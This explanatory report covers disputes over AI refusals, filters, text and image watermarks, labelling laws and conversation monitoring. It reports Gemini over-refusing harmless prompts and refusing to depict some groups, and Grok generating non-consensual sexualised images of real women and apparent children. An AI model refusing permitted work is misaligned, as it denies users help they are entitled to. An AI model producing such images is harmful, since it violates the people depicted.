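Users first complained about sex, privacy and a product that had got worse. Political complaints became prominent in February 2024, about three weeks after Google's Gemini app began to make images of people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* lists historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis, America's Founding Fathers and US senators from the 1800s among the results that spread online. Users also found that Gemini sometimes refused to draw white people.

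Critics took this as proof of Google's politics. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that Elon Musk and others called the company "woke". Musk also accused it of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to IANS (2024). An opinion piece in TIME made a broader and better case about over-refusal. When its writers asked ChatGPT and Gemini about Lenny Bruce, an American comedian prosecuted for obscenity, both chatbots praised him for expanding free speech and then refused to quote him.

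Google paused images of people on Thursday 22 February, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports. The next day Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave the company's explanation. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, described two faults:

- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players, because its users live all over the world. The tuning did not allow for requests where a range made no sense, such as a particular historical group.
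- Over time the model had become much more cautious than Google intended. It treated harmless prompts as sensitive and refused them.

Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group. Critics were right that someone at Google had made a choice about diversity, but the choice had a reasonable purpose, since earlier image generators tended to stereotype women and minorities. Nothing in the episode shows that anyone chose to remove white people from history. The pictures embarrassed Google within days, and a deliberate policy of that kind would be unlikely to have produced images of Black Nazis.

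Bad performance is therefore the strongest explanation for the pause, and the political uproar probably made it come sooner. India's government also applied a little pressure when its junior technology minister said that Gemini might have broken Indian law. But he was talking about the chatbot's conduct more generally, and there is no sign that he caused the pause.

After people complained that Gemini refused to draw some kinds of people, Google stopped it from drawing people at all for six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the feature's return to 28 August. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, paying users got it first, starting in English, after extra testing. Google corrected the fault that had caused the outcry but kept the refusals that few people had objected to. Gemini still would not make photorealistic images of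 identifiable people, any depictions of children, or images with excessive gore, violence or sex.

### The turn to fewer refusals

By early 2025 companies were saying they wanted their models to refuse fewer requests. On 12 February OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI said the new version embraced "intellectual freedom", meaning that people should be able to explore and debate any subject without arbitrary restrictions. Under it, a model should still refuse to give detailed instructions for a bomb, but should answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully and without an agenda.

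The same week, OpenAI removed many of the orange warnings that ChatGPT had shown beside messages that might break its rules. A system separate from the model had produced the warnings, so removing them made ChatGPT look less restrictive without changing what the model would answer.

Meta followed in April with Llama 4. Besides the fall in political refusals described earlier, it reported that the model refused one side of a debate but not the other in less than 1% of cases. Meta also said that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean about half as often as its predecessor, and about as often as Musk's chatbot, Grok. The comparison with Grok suggests that Meta was thinking about competitors as well as the critics in Washington. These results come from Meta's own tests, but outside audits also found few refusals from Llama 4 and falling rates at other companies.

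The revised Model Spec appeared three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, when Meta had just dropped its US fact-checkers, so political pressure may seem to explain it. OpenAI denied that it was trying to please the new administration, and there is some support for the denial. The first Model Spec, published in May 2024, already told models to assume good intentions, and refusing harmless requests makes an assistant a worse product whichever government is in power.

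Brookings tested whether chatbots had also moved to the right. Late in 2025 it gave seven of them two political quizzes, with 62 and 16 questions, and compared some of the results with an earlier analysis by David Rozado. Mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered. Only Grok had clearly shifted right, and only on one quiz; the other placed it among "establishment liberals".

Quizzes are a crude measure of political opinion, but companies giving in to conservatives would have had more reason to change their models' answers than to leave them as they were. Refusals also didn't fall in every model. Gemini declined to take the quizzes no matter how often the researchers pressed it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more of the questions than Sonnet 4 had. A company may want its model to help users argue for their opinions without offering any of its own.

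Political pressure may still have influenced how companies described the change. "Intellectual freedom" is a grand term for a reduction in false alarms, and it gave OpenAI an answer to politicians who accused AI companies of censorship.

OpenAI became more restrictive again within months, for a different reason. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o, a model that some users had grown attached to, with GPT-5, then restored the old model for paying customers within days of their protests. In late August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. A week later, on 2 September, OpenAI said it would send conversations showing acute distress to its slower "reasoning" models. In late September paying customers who used GPT-4o noticed that another model sometimes answered when they wrote about something emotional.

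Users complained that OpenAI was treating paying adults like children and switching models without telling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked. This made the switching slightly more visible, but OpenAI did not remove it. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that caution about mental health had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He promised looser rules for adults, including allowing erotica from December, but OpenAI missed that date. In February 2026 the company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

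The grief resembled the reaction to Replika. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes further work by De Freitas and others on both events, as well as a collection of 30 disruptions to AI companions. It reports that signs of anxiety and stress on Reddit rose immediately after these disruptions, as did posts related to suicide. But the companies responded differently. Luka stood to lose much of its income if its romantic customers left. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, few of whom still chose GPT-4o, and faced a lawsuit over a death.

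### Complaints about Gemini's filters in 2026

Google's users describe a similar tightening in 2026. The largest complaint is a thread on Google's developer forum, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, which had 322 replies and about 22,300 views by 20 November. AI Studio is a website that gives people more control over Google's models than the ordinary Gemini app does. Many of those complaining write fiction. They say that since about March a filter has deleted whole replies after the model finishes them, instead of cutting them off partway as it used to, and that it blocks harmless scenes.

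AI Studio has settings that are supposed to let users loosen the filter. Users in the thread quote Logan Kilpatrick, who speaks for Google there, as saying that these settings control a "very old set of safety filters" that mostly no longer applies. If so, the settings have almost no effect, and responses are blocked by another filter that users cannot adjust.

When people posted about a rush of error messages, Kilpatrick said he had asked his team to clean them up. Google fixed the notice without changing the filter. One user thanked him but added, "We are primarily concerned about censorship, not error display."

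The evidence about the main Gemini app is weaker. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, says that an update around 26 August made the app refuse ordinary fiction and even a question about converting a document. It cites an app-tracking site for a fall in Gemini's store rating from 4.66 to 3.86. The post gives two dates for one of its user reports, one of them later than the post itself, so its details need checking. A lower rating after an update also can't show which part of the update people disliked.

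Many users think Gemini has got worse. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) describes a poll of more than 1,200 readers of the website Android Authority, in which over 60% said so. The question did not mention filters, and readers with a grievance were probably more likely to vote. Another contributor to the forum thread blames the filter but also lists lower usage limits, shorter answers, a shortage of computing power and models that agree too readily.

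In July a Google vice president, Josh Woodward, asked users what Gemini still did badly and received more than 1,700 replies. Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026) reports that the most common complaint was unreliable connections to Google's other products. Google agreed to work on most of the top ten requests but refused to relax its limits on images of celebrities.

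Google does not appear to have announced any reversal of the tighter filters. Its users' complaints resemble those about AI Dungeon, but a few hundred writers matter less to Google than they did to AI Dungeon's developer, a startup with 20 employees. There is also no good evidence that Google had a political motive. One contributor suspected the EU's AI Act was the reason, but the theory came from Gemini.

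### Grok's images of real people

In January 2026 the company being criticised made the charge of censorship itself. Grok, from Musk's company xAI, is built into X, and from late December users had been replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis. Grok often complied, in public, and some of the photographs showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

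Governments demanded that X stop this, and Musk said that they wanted "any excuse for censorship". But X gave way in two steps. On 9 January it let only paying subscribers request images from Grok on X. This reduced the number of images but didn't forbid any, and people could still make them in Grok's separate app. On 14 January the company said it had blocked Grok on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

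Between those dates, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. California's attorney general opened another on the day of the second announcement. The timing closely fits the government threats, which explain X's retreat better than a change in its executives' views would. This looks like jawboning, so Musk's complaint was not absurd on its face.

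It failed partly because much of the material was already illegal. Officials who enforce a law against sexual images of children are not suppressing lawful speech, and many countries also forbid sexual images of adults made without their consent. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish such images, including those made with AI. Musk also could not count on his usual allies. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who sponsored the act and often criticizes online censorship, said that many of Grok's images violated the law and called for guardrails.

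The people harmed were also easy to identify. When AI Dungeon blocked a story about a ballerina, the mistake hurt the user, and no real person needed protection from the story. The women in Grok's pictures had posted ordinary photographs and had not consented to the images Grok made. Their objection wasn't partisan, and the images expressed no opinion a government might have wanted to silence. Surveys had suggested how the public would react, since they found little support anywhere even for deepfakes of politicians, which can at least make a political point.

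The limits did not fully work. Reporters who tested Grok after both announcements could still get sexualised images of real people from it. The pressure continued, and the EU later banned AI "nudification" apps.

Limits on sexual images of children have survived all of these disputes in some form. Latitude kept its rule when it ended human review, and Stability AI kept a filter when it raised the threshold almost to the maximum. Users who protested against either company mostly accepted the aim but objected to false alarms or invasions of privacy. Musk could not point to a comparable fault, because Grok had refused too little.

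## Why do watermarks and AI labels meet resistance?

The charge of censorship fits watermarks and provenance labels less well than it fits refusals and filters, because they tell the user where content came from instead of withholding it. Resistance comes mainly from people who fear that a mark will expose them or lead to a false accusation, and from writers who don't want software to choose words for any purpose other than serving the reader.

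### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a way to leave a pattern in those draws:

1. A secret key and the preceding text set a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part.
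2. The model adds a small bonus to the score of every green token and then draws as usual. The split changes at each step, so no word is always green and a reader notices nothing.
3. A detector that has the key rebuilds each split and counts the green tokens.

Suppose that half the vocabulary is green at each step and the detector checks a text of 200 tokens. A person writing without the key will use about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or 7.07. A count of 130 is 30 above the expected number, so z = 30/7.07, about 4.2. Roughly 11 in a million unwatermarked texts of that length would score that high by chance. The 2023 paper considers a threshold of z = 4, which would wrongly flag about 30 in a million. Both rates treat each token as a separate coin toss, so they are less reliable for repetitive text.

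The method works only where more than one word would fit. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached "Principia". Only "Mathematica" can correctly come next, so that word can't carry a mark. Sums, facts and most computer code carry a weaker signal than an essay for the same reason.

Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that doesn't use a fixed bonus. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the model always needed a random number to choose between, say, "overcast" and "grey". That number now comes from the key and the last few words. Either word can still come up, but someone with the key can check whether a long run of choices matches the ones the key would have produced. This is much harder without the key, and Desyatirikov's outside audit of Claude, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), was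 inconclusive.

### The detector OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had a working text watermark years before it used one. The Wall Street Journal revealed the watermark's existence in August 2024, citing internal documents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), the tool had been ready for about a year, and sources described it as 99.9% effective given enough text.

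Willison (2024) quotes the Journal's account of two OpenAI surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69% of ChatGPT users expected cheating-detection technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

The two results are compatible. Most people read other people's text and would like to know who wrote it, while ChatGPT's users would be the ones suspected. The users' worry was also reasonable, because "99.9% effective" doesn't measure how often the detector would wrongly flag text written entirely by a person. OpenAI said that these errors were rare but that they add up. At the rate in the worked example, checking 100 million honest essays would wrongly flag about 1,100 of them.

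OpenAI gave another reason in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). Its research suggested that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. The company also conceded that people determined to hide their use of ChatGPT could evade the watermark, which meant it would mostly catch people who weren't trying to deceive anyone.

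These objections have very little to do with politics. Nobody in the surveys seems to have worried that OpenAI would watermark only conservative essays and not liberal ones. Fear of losing customers probably mattered at least as much as fairness, since the 30% who might leave were thinking of a rival without a watermark. Willison points out that a determined cheat could use another company's model, so a company that acted alone would lose customers without solving the problem.

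A law that binds every company changes that calculation, and OpenAI's behaviour since then supports this reading. In October 2026 it announced it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union, where the law now requires marking. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that nothing changes by default elsewhere, though businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on in any country. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) still describes the technology as early and significantly limited.

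Its published test results show why it remained cautious. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. If a teacher checked 1,000 answers of 200 tokens, 100 of them written by ChatGPT, the detector would catch about 80 of those and also flag about nine of the 900 written by students, so roughly one accusation in ten would be false. A stricter threshold would falsely flag fewer students but miss more of ChatGPT's work.

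OpenAI has therefore limited the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. This makes careless accusations less likely, but an accused student can't run the test to clear their name.

### The protest over Claude

Anthropic, by contrast, announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would mark their text everywhere, because it had no durable way to limit the mark to Europe. Dozens of people soon wrote on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Business Insider interviewed four who had left. 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, says some feared clients would find traces of AI in their work. Anthropic said it had seen no rise in cancellations.

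One of the four, Arturo Villarroya, works in public policy and had paid at least $100 a month. He worried that his own writing would be watermarked even if Claude only translated it, checked the spelling or tidied the citations. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the same concern about press officers who draft a release themselves and ask Claude to clean it up.

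They are right about translation, where Claude chooses every word, but mostly wrong about proofreading, where Claude keeps nearly all the writer's words and a few corrected commas give the detector almost nothing to count. Between those cases the mark is ambiguous, and Anthropic admits that it cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A lawyer or an examiner may overlook that ambiguity. The US law firm ArentFox Schiff, in its note *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, expects that watermarks could become evidence in authorship disputes.

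Writers had a different complaint. Gruber (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* that a tool should not give up "an iota of clarity" to hide clues about a text's origin. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* added that AI companies treat words as interchangeable.

Anthropic replied by citing two tests by Google DeepMind. Gemini users rated answers with and without a watermark about equally, and people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Neither test would satisfy a writer who thinks that "overcast" and "grey" are never quite equivalent. But Claude also picks between them by chance without a watermark, so the complaint is about how language models write. The complaint is stronger against the green-list method, which favours some words for reasons unrelated to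 style.

Neither the subscribers nor the writers complained mainly about censorship. Anthropic kept the watermark and extended it. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models, including many released before the announcement. Anthropic has been slower to open access to the detector. It had planned a free tool that users could run themselves, but for now it offers a private preview to selected businesses and to groups such as regulators, police, journalists, researchers and schools.

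Even Grok now has a watermark, although Koopman's (2026) *ChatGPT might follow Claude's watermark pledge* reported in August that Elon Musk's chatbot was likely to take a different approach from its rivals. SpaceXSI's *Output Watermarking*, the developer documentation for Grok, describes an invisible mark on text that businesses generate with it, though a customer's administrator can opt out. Google, by contrast, has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 without a push from the law, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*.

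### Images, audio and what labels do to trust

Companies marked pictures earlier and with less hesitation. OpenAI argued in 2024 that fake images and recordings were more dangerous than fake text, and there is also less risk of accusing a student of cheating. Two techniques now usually work together:

- Content Credentials are signed notes attached to a file, in a format set by an industry group called C2PA. They can record which tool made a picture and how someone later edited it. The signature reveals whether anyone has altered the note, but the note often gets lost as files pass between apps.
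- A watermark such as Google's SynthID sits in the picture or sound itself. It holds much less information than a credential but is harder to lose.

OpenAI began attaching credentials to its images in 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and opened a website where anyone can check a file for its marks. If the site finds none, the result is inconclusive, because the file may have lost its marks or come from another company's model. Claude also attaches credentials to the image files it makes.

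Even when AI companies label their content, viewers may not see the label. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look.

When platforms do show labels, editing causes the same problem as it does for Claude's watermark. Meta began labeling pictures "Made with AI" in 2024, based partly on data in the files. Photographers protested when the label appeared on real photographs that they had only retouched. Within weeks Meta changed the wording to "AI info", and it later moved the label into a menu for pictures that AI had only edited. The label survived, but Meta narrowed it because it was misleading, not because anyone had shown it was censorship.

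Labels can also make people distrust accurate material. For a 2024 paper, the political scientists Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false". Many participants seem to have assumed that AI had produced the whole article without supervision.

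A label doesn't necessarily protect people from persuasion. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments for public policies. They told some participants that AI had written the argument, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The arguments changed people's opinions by about the same amount in all three groups, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

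The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they measured different things. Readers have to take a headline on trust, and a label gives them a reason to doubt it. They can judge an argument by its reasons, which a label doesn't change. Labels are therefore likely to have more effect on faked news footage than on political essays, but they will also somewhat reduce trust in honest publishers that use AI for routine work.

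### Three laws with different demands

China, California and the European Union have all written marking into law:

| Law | Start | Content | Hidden mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Required in the file's data | Required where content might mislead the public |
| California's SB 942 | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio and video | Required | The company must offer users the choice |
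| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Text, images, audio and video | Required | Required for deepfakes and some text on public matters |

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, applies to companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. A second law, AB 853, postponed its start by seven months from 1 January 2026. Companies must provide a free detection tool and can face penalties of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The act does not cover text, so it avoids the hardest disputes about detection. CEPA, a US policy institute, notes that no federal law requires watermarks.

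The European rule gives AI providers and professional users separate duties. Article 50(2) requires providers to ensure that their systems' outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format", as quoted in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026), a law scholar's commentary on Claude's watermark. Professional users, according to Silicon Canals, must give people a clear notice in narrower cases, such as deepfakes and public-interest text that no one has reviewed. An AI-written article needs no visible label if an editor takes responsibility for it.

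The duty to mark does not apply when AI only helps with standard editing, but Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude can mark a text it only proofread. The people who complained about proofreading were therefore objecting partly to how Anthropic complies, not to the law itself. Meanwhile, a newspaper can print an article written entirely by Claude without telling its readers.

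Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to Opper's *EU AI Act Article 50*. The European Commission had proposed 2 February 2027, a date that still appears in some guides, but lawmakers shortened the delay. New systems had no extra time. The Commission's guidelines also came late, on 20 July according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), less than two weeks before the duty began.

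The law requires only what is technically feasible, and the technology is still immature. A study for the European Commission (2026) judged methods for marking text by how well they identify AI writing, withstand editing, work across subjects, let outsiders check a text and fit with other companies' methods. It called them promising, which is modest praise given that companies had to install them within months. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, nevertheless signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply.

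China's measures go furthest. AI services must add hidden data that names the provider and gives the content a reference number. Platforms must check uploaded files for that data and label each post as confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. A user may ask for a copy with no visible label, but the service must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

### Does a label restrict speech?

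Free-speech critics object to visible labels as compelled speech. A mandatory "made with AI" label across a satirist's fake speech may ruin the joke, and the experiments on headlines suggest that labels can also make true reports less credible. The EU has tried to reduce the problem by letting artists and satirists disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

Critics also worry about anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because unpopular speakers may need to hide their names to avoid retaliation. Anthropic says its watermark does not identify any user, organisation or conversation, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it has found a mark. California's act bars its public detection tools from revealing personal data.

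Those protections are incomplete. An investigator could not identify a leaflet's writer from its watermark alone, but could use it to work out which company might have a record of the conversation, then ask that company to search for the leaflet's wording. The investigator could make such a request without a watermark, but would have less idea which company to ask. The danger is plainer in China, which punishes political speech and where the authorities can use the reference number and the record of unlabelled copies to help trace a file to the person who made it.

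Defenders of labels reply that labels don't remove anything. Satire, leaflets and essays all remain available, and readers know more about them than before. This is a strong reply to the charge of censorship, especially for hidden marks, which don't change how the work looks. It would be weaker if platforms showed marked posts to fewer people, as Facebook did with posts that fact-checkers had rated false. Marking rules don't require platforms to do this, but a machine-readable mark would make it easy.

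### Why these rules have lasted

Marking rules have so far outlasted many restrictions on content, though they have changed. Legislators delayed SB 942 and part of Article 50 to give companies more time, not to satisfy complaints about speech.

A watermark has no obvious political side. A watermarking tool marks essays for and against gun control in the same way. A hate speech filter, by contrast, needs someone to decide what is hateful, and people who distrust that person have grounds to object. The watermark's neutrality probably reduces resistance to it, since much of the opposition to moderation came from distrust of whoever applied the rules.

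Users also seldom notice a watermark. People are annoyed at once when a filter deletes their story, and they can post the error message, but a watermarked essay does its owner no harm unless somebody checks it, which few people can do at present. The limits on detectors have probably kept the protest small, but they also make watermarks of little use to ordinary readers. If schools and employers start checking text routinely, the false accusations that OpenAI's users predicted in 2023 could cause a more serious backlash than any so far.

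The law's effect on competition seems to matter most for text. OpenAI didn't use its watermark while it could lose customers to rivals without one, then switched it on in Europe, where its rivals had the same duty. Google started watermarking before it had to, so a law isn't always necessary. But comparing OpenAI's European and American users comes closest to a controlled test, because the company and the product are the same and the main difference is the legal duty.

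It is too early to call this a lasting success. Article 50 has applied to new systems for only four months, and the extra time for older ones ended this week. Marking outside Europe depends largely on companies' own choices. Anthropic has said it will keep looking at other approaches to its worldwide watermark. If it finds a reliable way to tell where users are, it may remove the mark for Claude's American customers without any government repealing a rule.

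## Does monitoring of private conversations survive being called surveillance?

Monitoring usually survives being called surveillance, although Apple gave up a plan to scan its customers' photos. OpenAI kept reviewing ChatGPT conversations after an outcry in 2025 and has since loosened its rules for reporting users to the police. The European Union let companies' legal permission to scan private messages lapse in April 2026, then restored it within four months.

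The complaint about surveillance differs from the one about censorship because monitoring doesn't withhold an answer, as a refusal visibly does. Users usually never learn that anyone read their questions. They may stop asking questions, or fear a later harm such as a leak or a visit from the police.

A better filter can satisfy people who complain about over-refusal, but it does little for people who don't want strangers reading their conversations. AI Dungeon's players, for example, objected to staff reading their stories.

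In US law, surveillance falls mainly under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, rather than the First. EFF explains that police need a warrant based on probable cause to compel a company to hand over a user's conversations. A company that chooses to search its own service doesn't need a warrant. But it generally can't volunteer what it finds to the authorities unless the material shows child abuse or an emergency threatens death or serious injury, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

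### Apple's photo scanner

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The check had four steps:

1. Child-safety organisations supplied hashes, short codes computed from images they had already identified. Apple's program, NeuralHash, used a neural network to give near-identical pictures the same code, so resizing a picture would not hide it.
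2. The phone computed a code for each photo, looked it up in an encrypted copy of the list, and attached an encrypted "voucher" to the upload. The phone never learned whether the photo had matched.
3. Each matching voucher carried one piece of a key. Apple could open the matching vouchers only when an account had produced about 30 of them.
4. An Apple employee would then look at small copies of the matching photos. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports.

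The threshold of 30 matches made accidental accusations very unlikely. Apple had found three false matches in a test on 100 million innocent photos, but assumed a rate of one in a million to be cautious. At that rate, an account with a million photos would have one false match on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be about e⁻¹/30!, or roughly 1 in 10³³. Apple promised only that the chance would be below one in a trillion a year.

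Errors are not independent if someone causes them on purpose. Within two weeks, researchers extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced different pictures with the same code. Apple answered that a second, secret check on its servers and the human reviewer would catch such tricks.

Most critics worried more about the list than about errors. The phone would search for whatever was on the list, which its owner couldn't read. A government could order Apple to add a banned cartoon or a photograph from a protest, and the software would find those just as well. More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. Apple said it would refuse such orders and use only hashes that organisations in at least two countries had supplied. The two-country rule made secret additions harder, but Apple already stored Chinese customers' iCloud data in China to comply with local law, so critics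 had some reason to doubt that it could always refuse.

Apple paused the plan on 3 September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had abandoned it. At the same time, it offered customers end-to-end encryption for their stored photos, so that only their own devices can decrypt them. In a 2023 letter to a child-safety group, Apple adopted its critics' argument, warning of a "slippery slope" from one kind of scanning to others. It kept a milder feature from the original announcement, which blurs nude pictures on children's phones and reports nothing to Apple.

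Apple could easily abandon its scanner because it had never run, so no investigation depended on it, and no law required it. Apple also advertised the iPhone as a private device, which made the charge of surveillance unusually damaging. Victims became more visible in 2024, when survivors of abuse sued Apple for abandoning the plan.

### OpenAI's reviewers

OpenAI was monitoring conversations before most users heard about it. On New Year's Day 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing himself and injuring seven people. After the police named him, an OpenAI investigator checked his account and found he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about phones he could activate without giving personal details. The Star reports that the company then set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, where an automated system posts alerts about users who raise concern.

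In August 2025 OpenAI described its review process in a blog post about users in distress. When its systems detected someone planning to harm others, a small team would review the conversations and could ban the account. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI might tell the police. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm to them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* notes that the post came amid news reports linking ChatGPT to violence, including a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

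Al-Sibai collected the reactions in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Some critics feared what armed police would do to someone in a mental health crisis. One user complained of a "carceral state", a phrase more common on the left. Charles McGuinness, an AI developer, recalled Edward Snowden's revelations about technology companies and US intelligence, and thought it reasonable to suspect that "interesting" conversations were already going to the government. A public defender worried about lawyers who use AI to write about their clients' crimes. People might also make threats in someone else's name to send the police to that person's home.

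Hardly any of these objections depended on OpenAI having a political bias. An opponent of policing and an opponent of big government can both dislike the same reviewer, even if they disagree about which posts a platform should remove. Ari Cohn of the free-speech group FIRE blamed the company's critics instead. "You wanted guardrails," he said, arguing that lawsuits and press campaigns over unwell users had made this outcome predictable.

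The anger did not change the policy. Users had no practical way to turn the monitoring off, and OpenAI was facing lawsuits over harm it had failed to prevent.

### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the secondary school. The Wall Street Journal then revealed that OpenAI's automated system had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence in June 2025, and that employees had discussed calling the police. They decided that the conversations showed no credible and imminent plan, and banned the account.

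Critics now blamed OpenAI for telling the police too little. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa on 24 February. The next day Justice Minister Sean Fraser said that if changes were not "forthcoming very quickly", the government would make them itself, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

OpenAI's answer came a day after Fraser's threat, in a letter to Solomon from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy. O’Leary (2026) promised that the company would:

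- keep revising its criteria for police referrals, with advice from the Canadian government and outside experts;
- set up direct contacts with the Canadian police;
- send users in distress to help in their own area;
- get better at catching banned users who open new accounts, since the attacker had opened a second one that OpenAI found only after the police released the name;
- review from time to time how sensitive its automated detection should be.

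The letter also shows that part of the change came before the shooting. OpenAI had stopped expecting a user to mention a target, a method and a time before it considered a threat imminent, a change the letter dates to "several months ago". O'Leary wrote that under the newer rules OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. The deaths and Fraser's threat probably explain the promises to Canada, but they can't explain the earlier rule change. Lawsuits and earlier violence are more likely reasons for it.

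In April 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman apologised to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as Futurism reported. The following week the company published its referral policy in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

### Too few reports or too many?

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues on privacy grounds against forcing companies to report more to the police. He separates rules about what a chatbot may say from rules that make a company watch what its users say. He argues that if the threshold for reporting is low, people who have done nothing wrong may face a police investigation. The same logic would apply to email, text messages and stored documents, because nearly everything people write now passes through some company. Geist thinks OpenAI's process was reasonable, and wants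 the law to make companies publish their criteria and the number of reports they file.

The number of conversations makes a low threshold hard to manage. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI described AutoInvestigator. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 100,000 each week would produce 8,000 mistaken alerts weekly. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

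Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told the Times that the police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible, and that chatbot companies should file reports on suspicious activity as banks do. He also thought OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that might make its product look bad. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, replied that a legal duty could backfire. If the law requires a company to search on behalf of the police, a court may treat the company as an agent of the government, and its searches may then violate the Fourth Amendment. Compulsory monitoring could therefore be on weaker legal ground in the United States than voluntary monitoring.

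The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes a compromise. A chatbot company would have to publish a policy on violent threats and follow it, and a person would review each case before the company reported a credible, specific and imminent threat. The company would have no general duty to monitor users, and could decide how to handle worrying but lawful conversations.

OpenAI referred users to police or other authorities more than 200 times between July and September 2026, or roughly 15 times a week. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure, did not break the total down by country, and did not say how many cases led to charges. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this number whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge or how many were mistakes.

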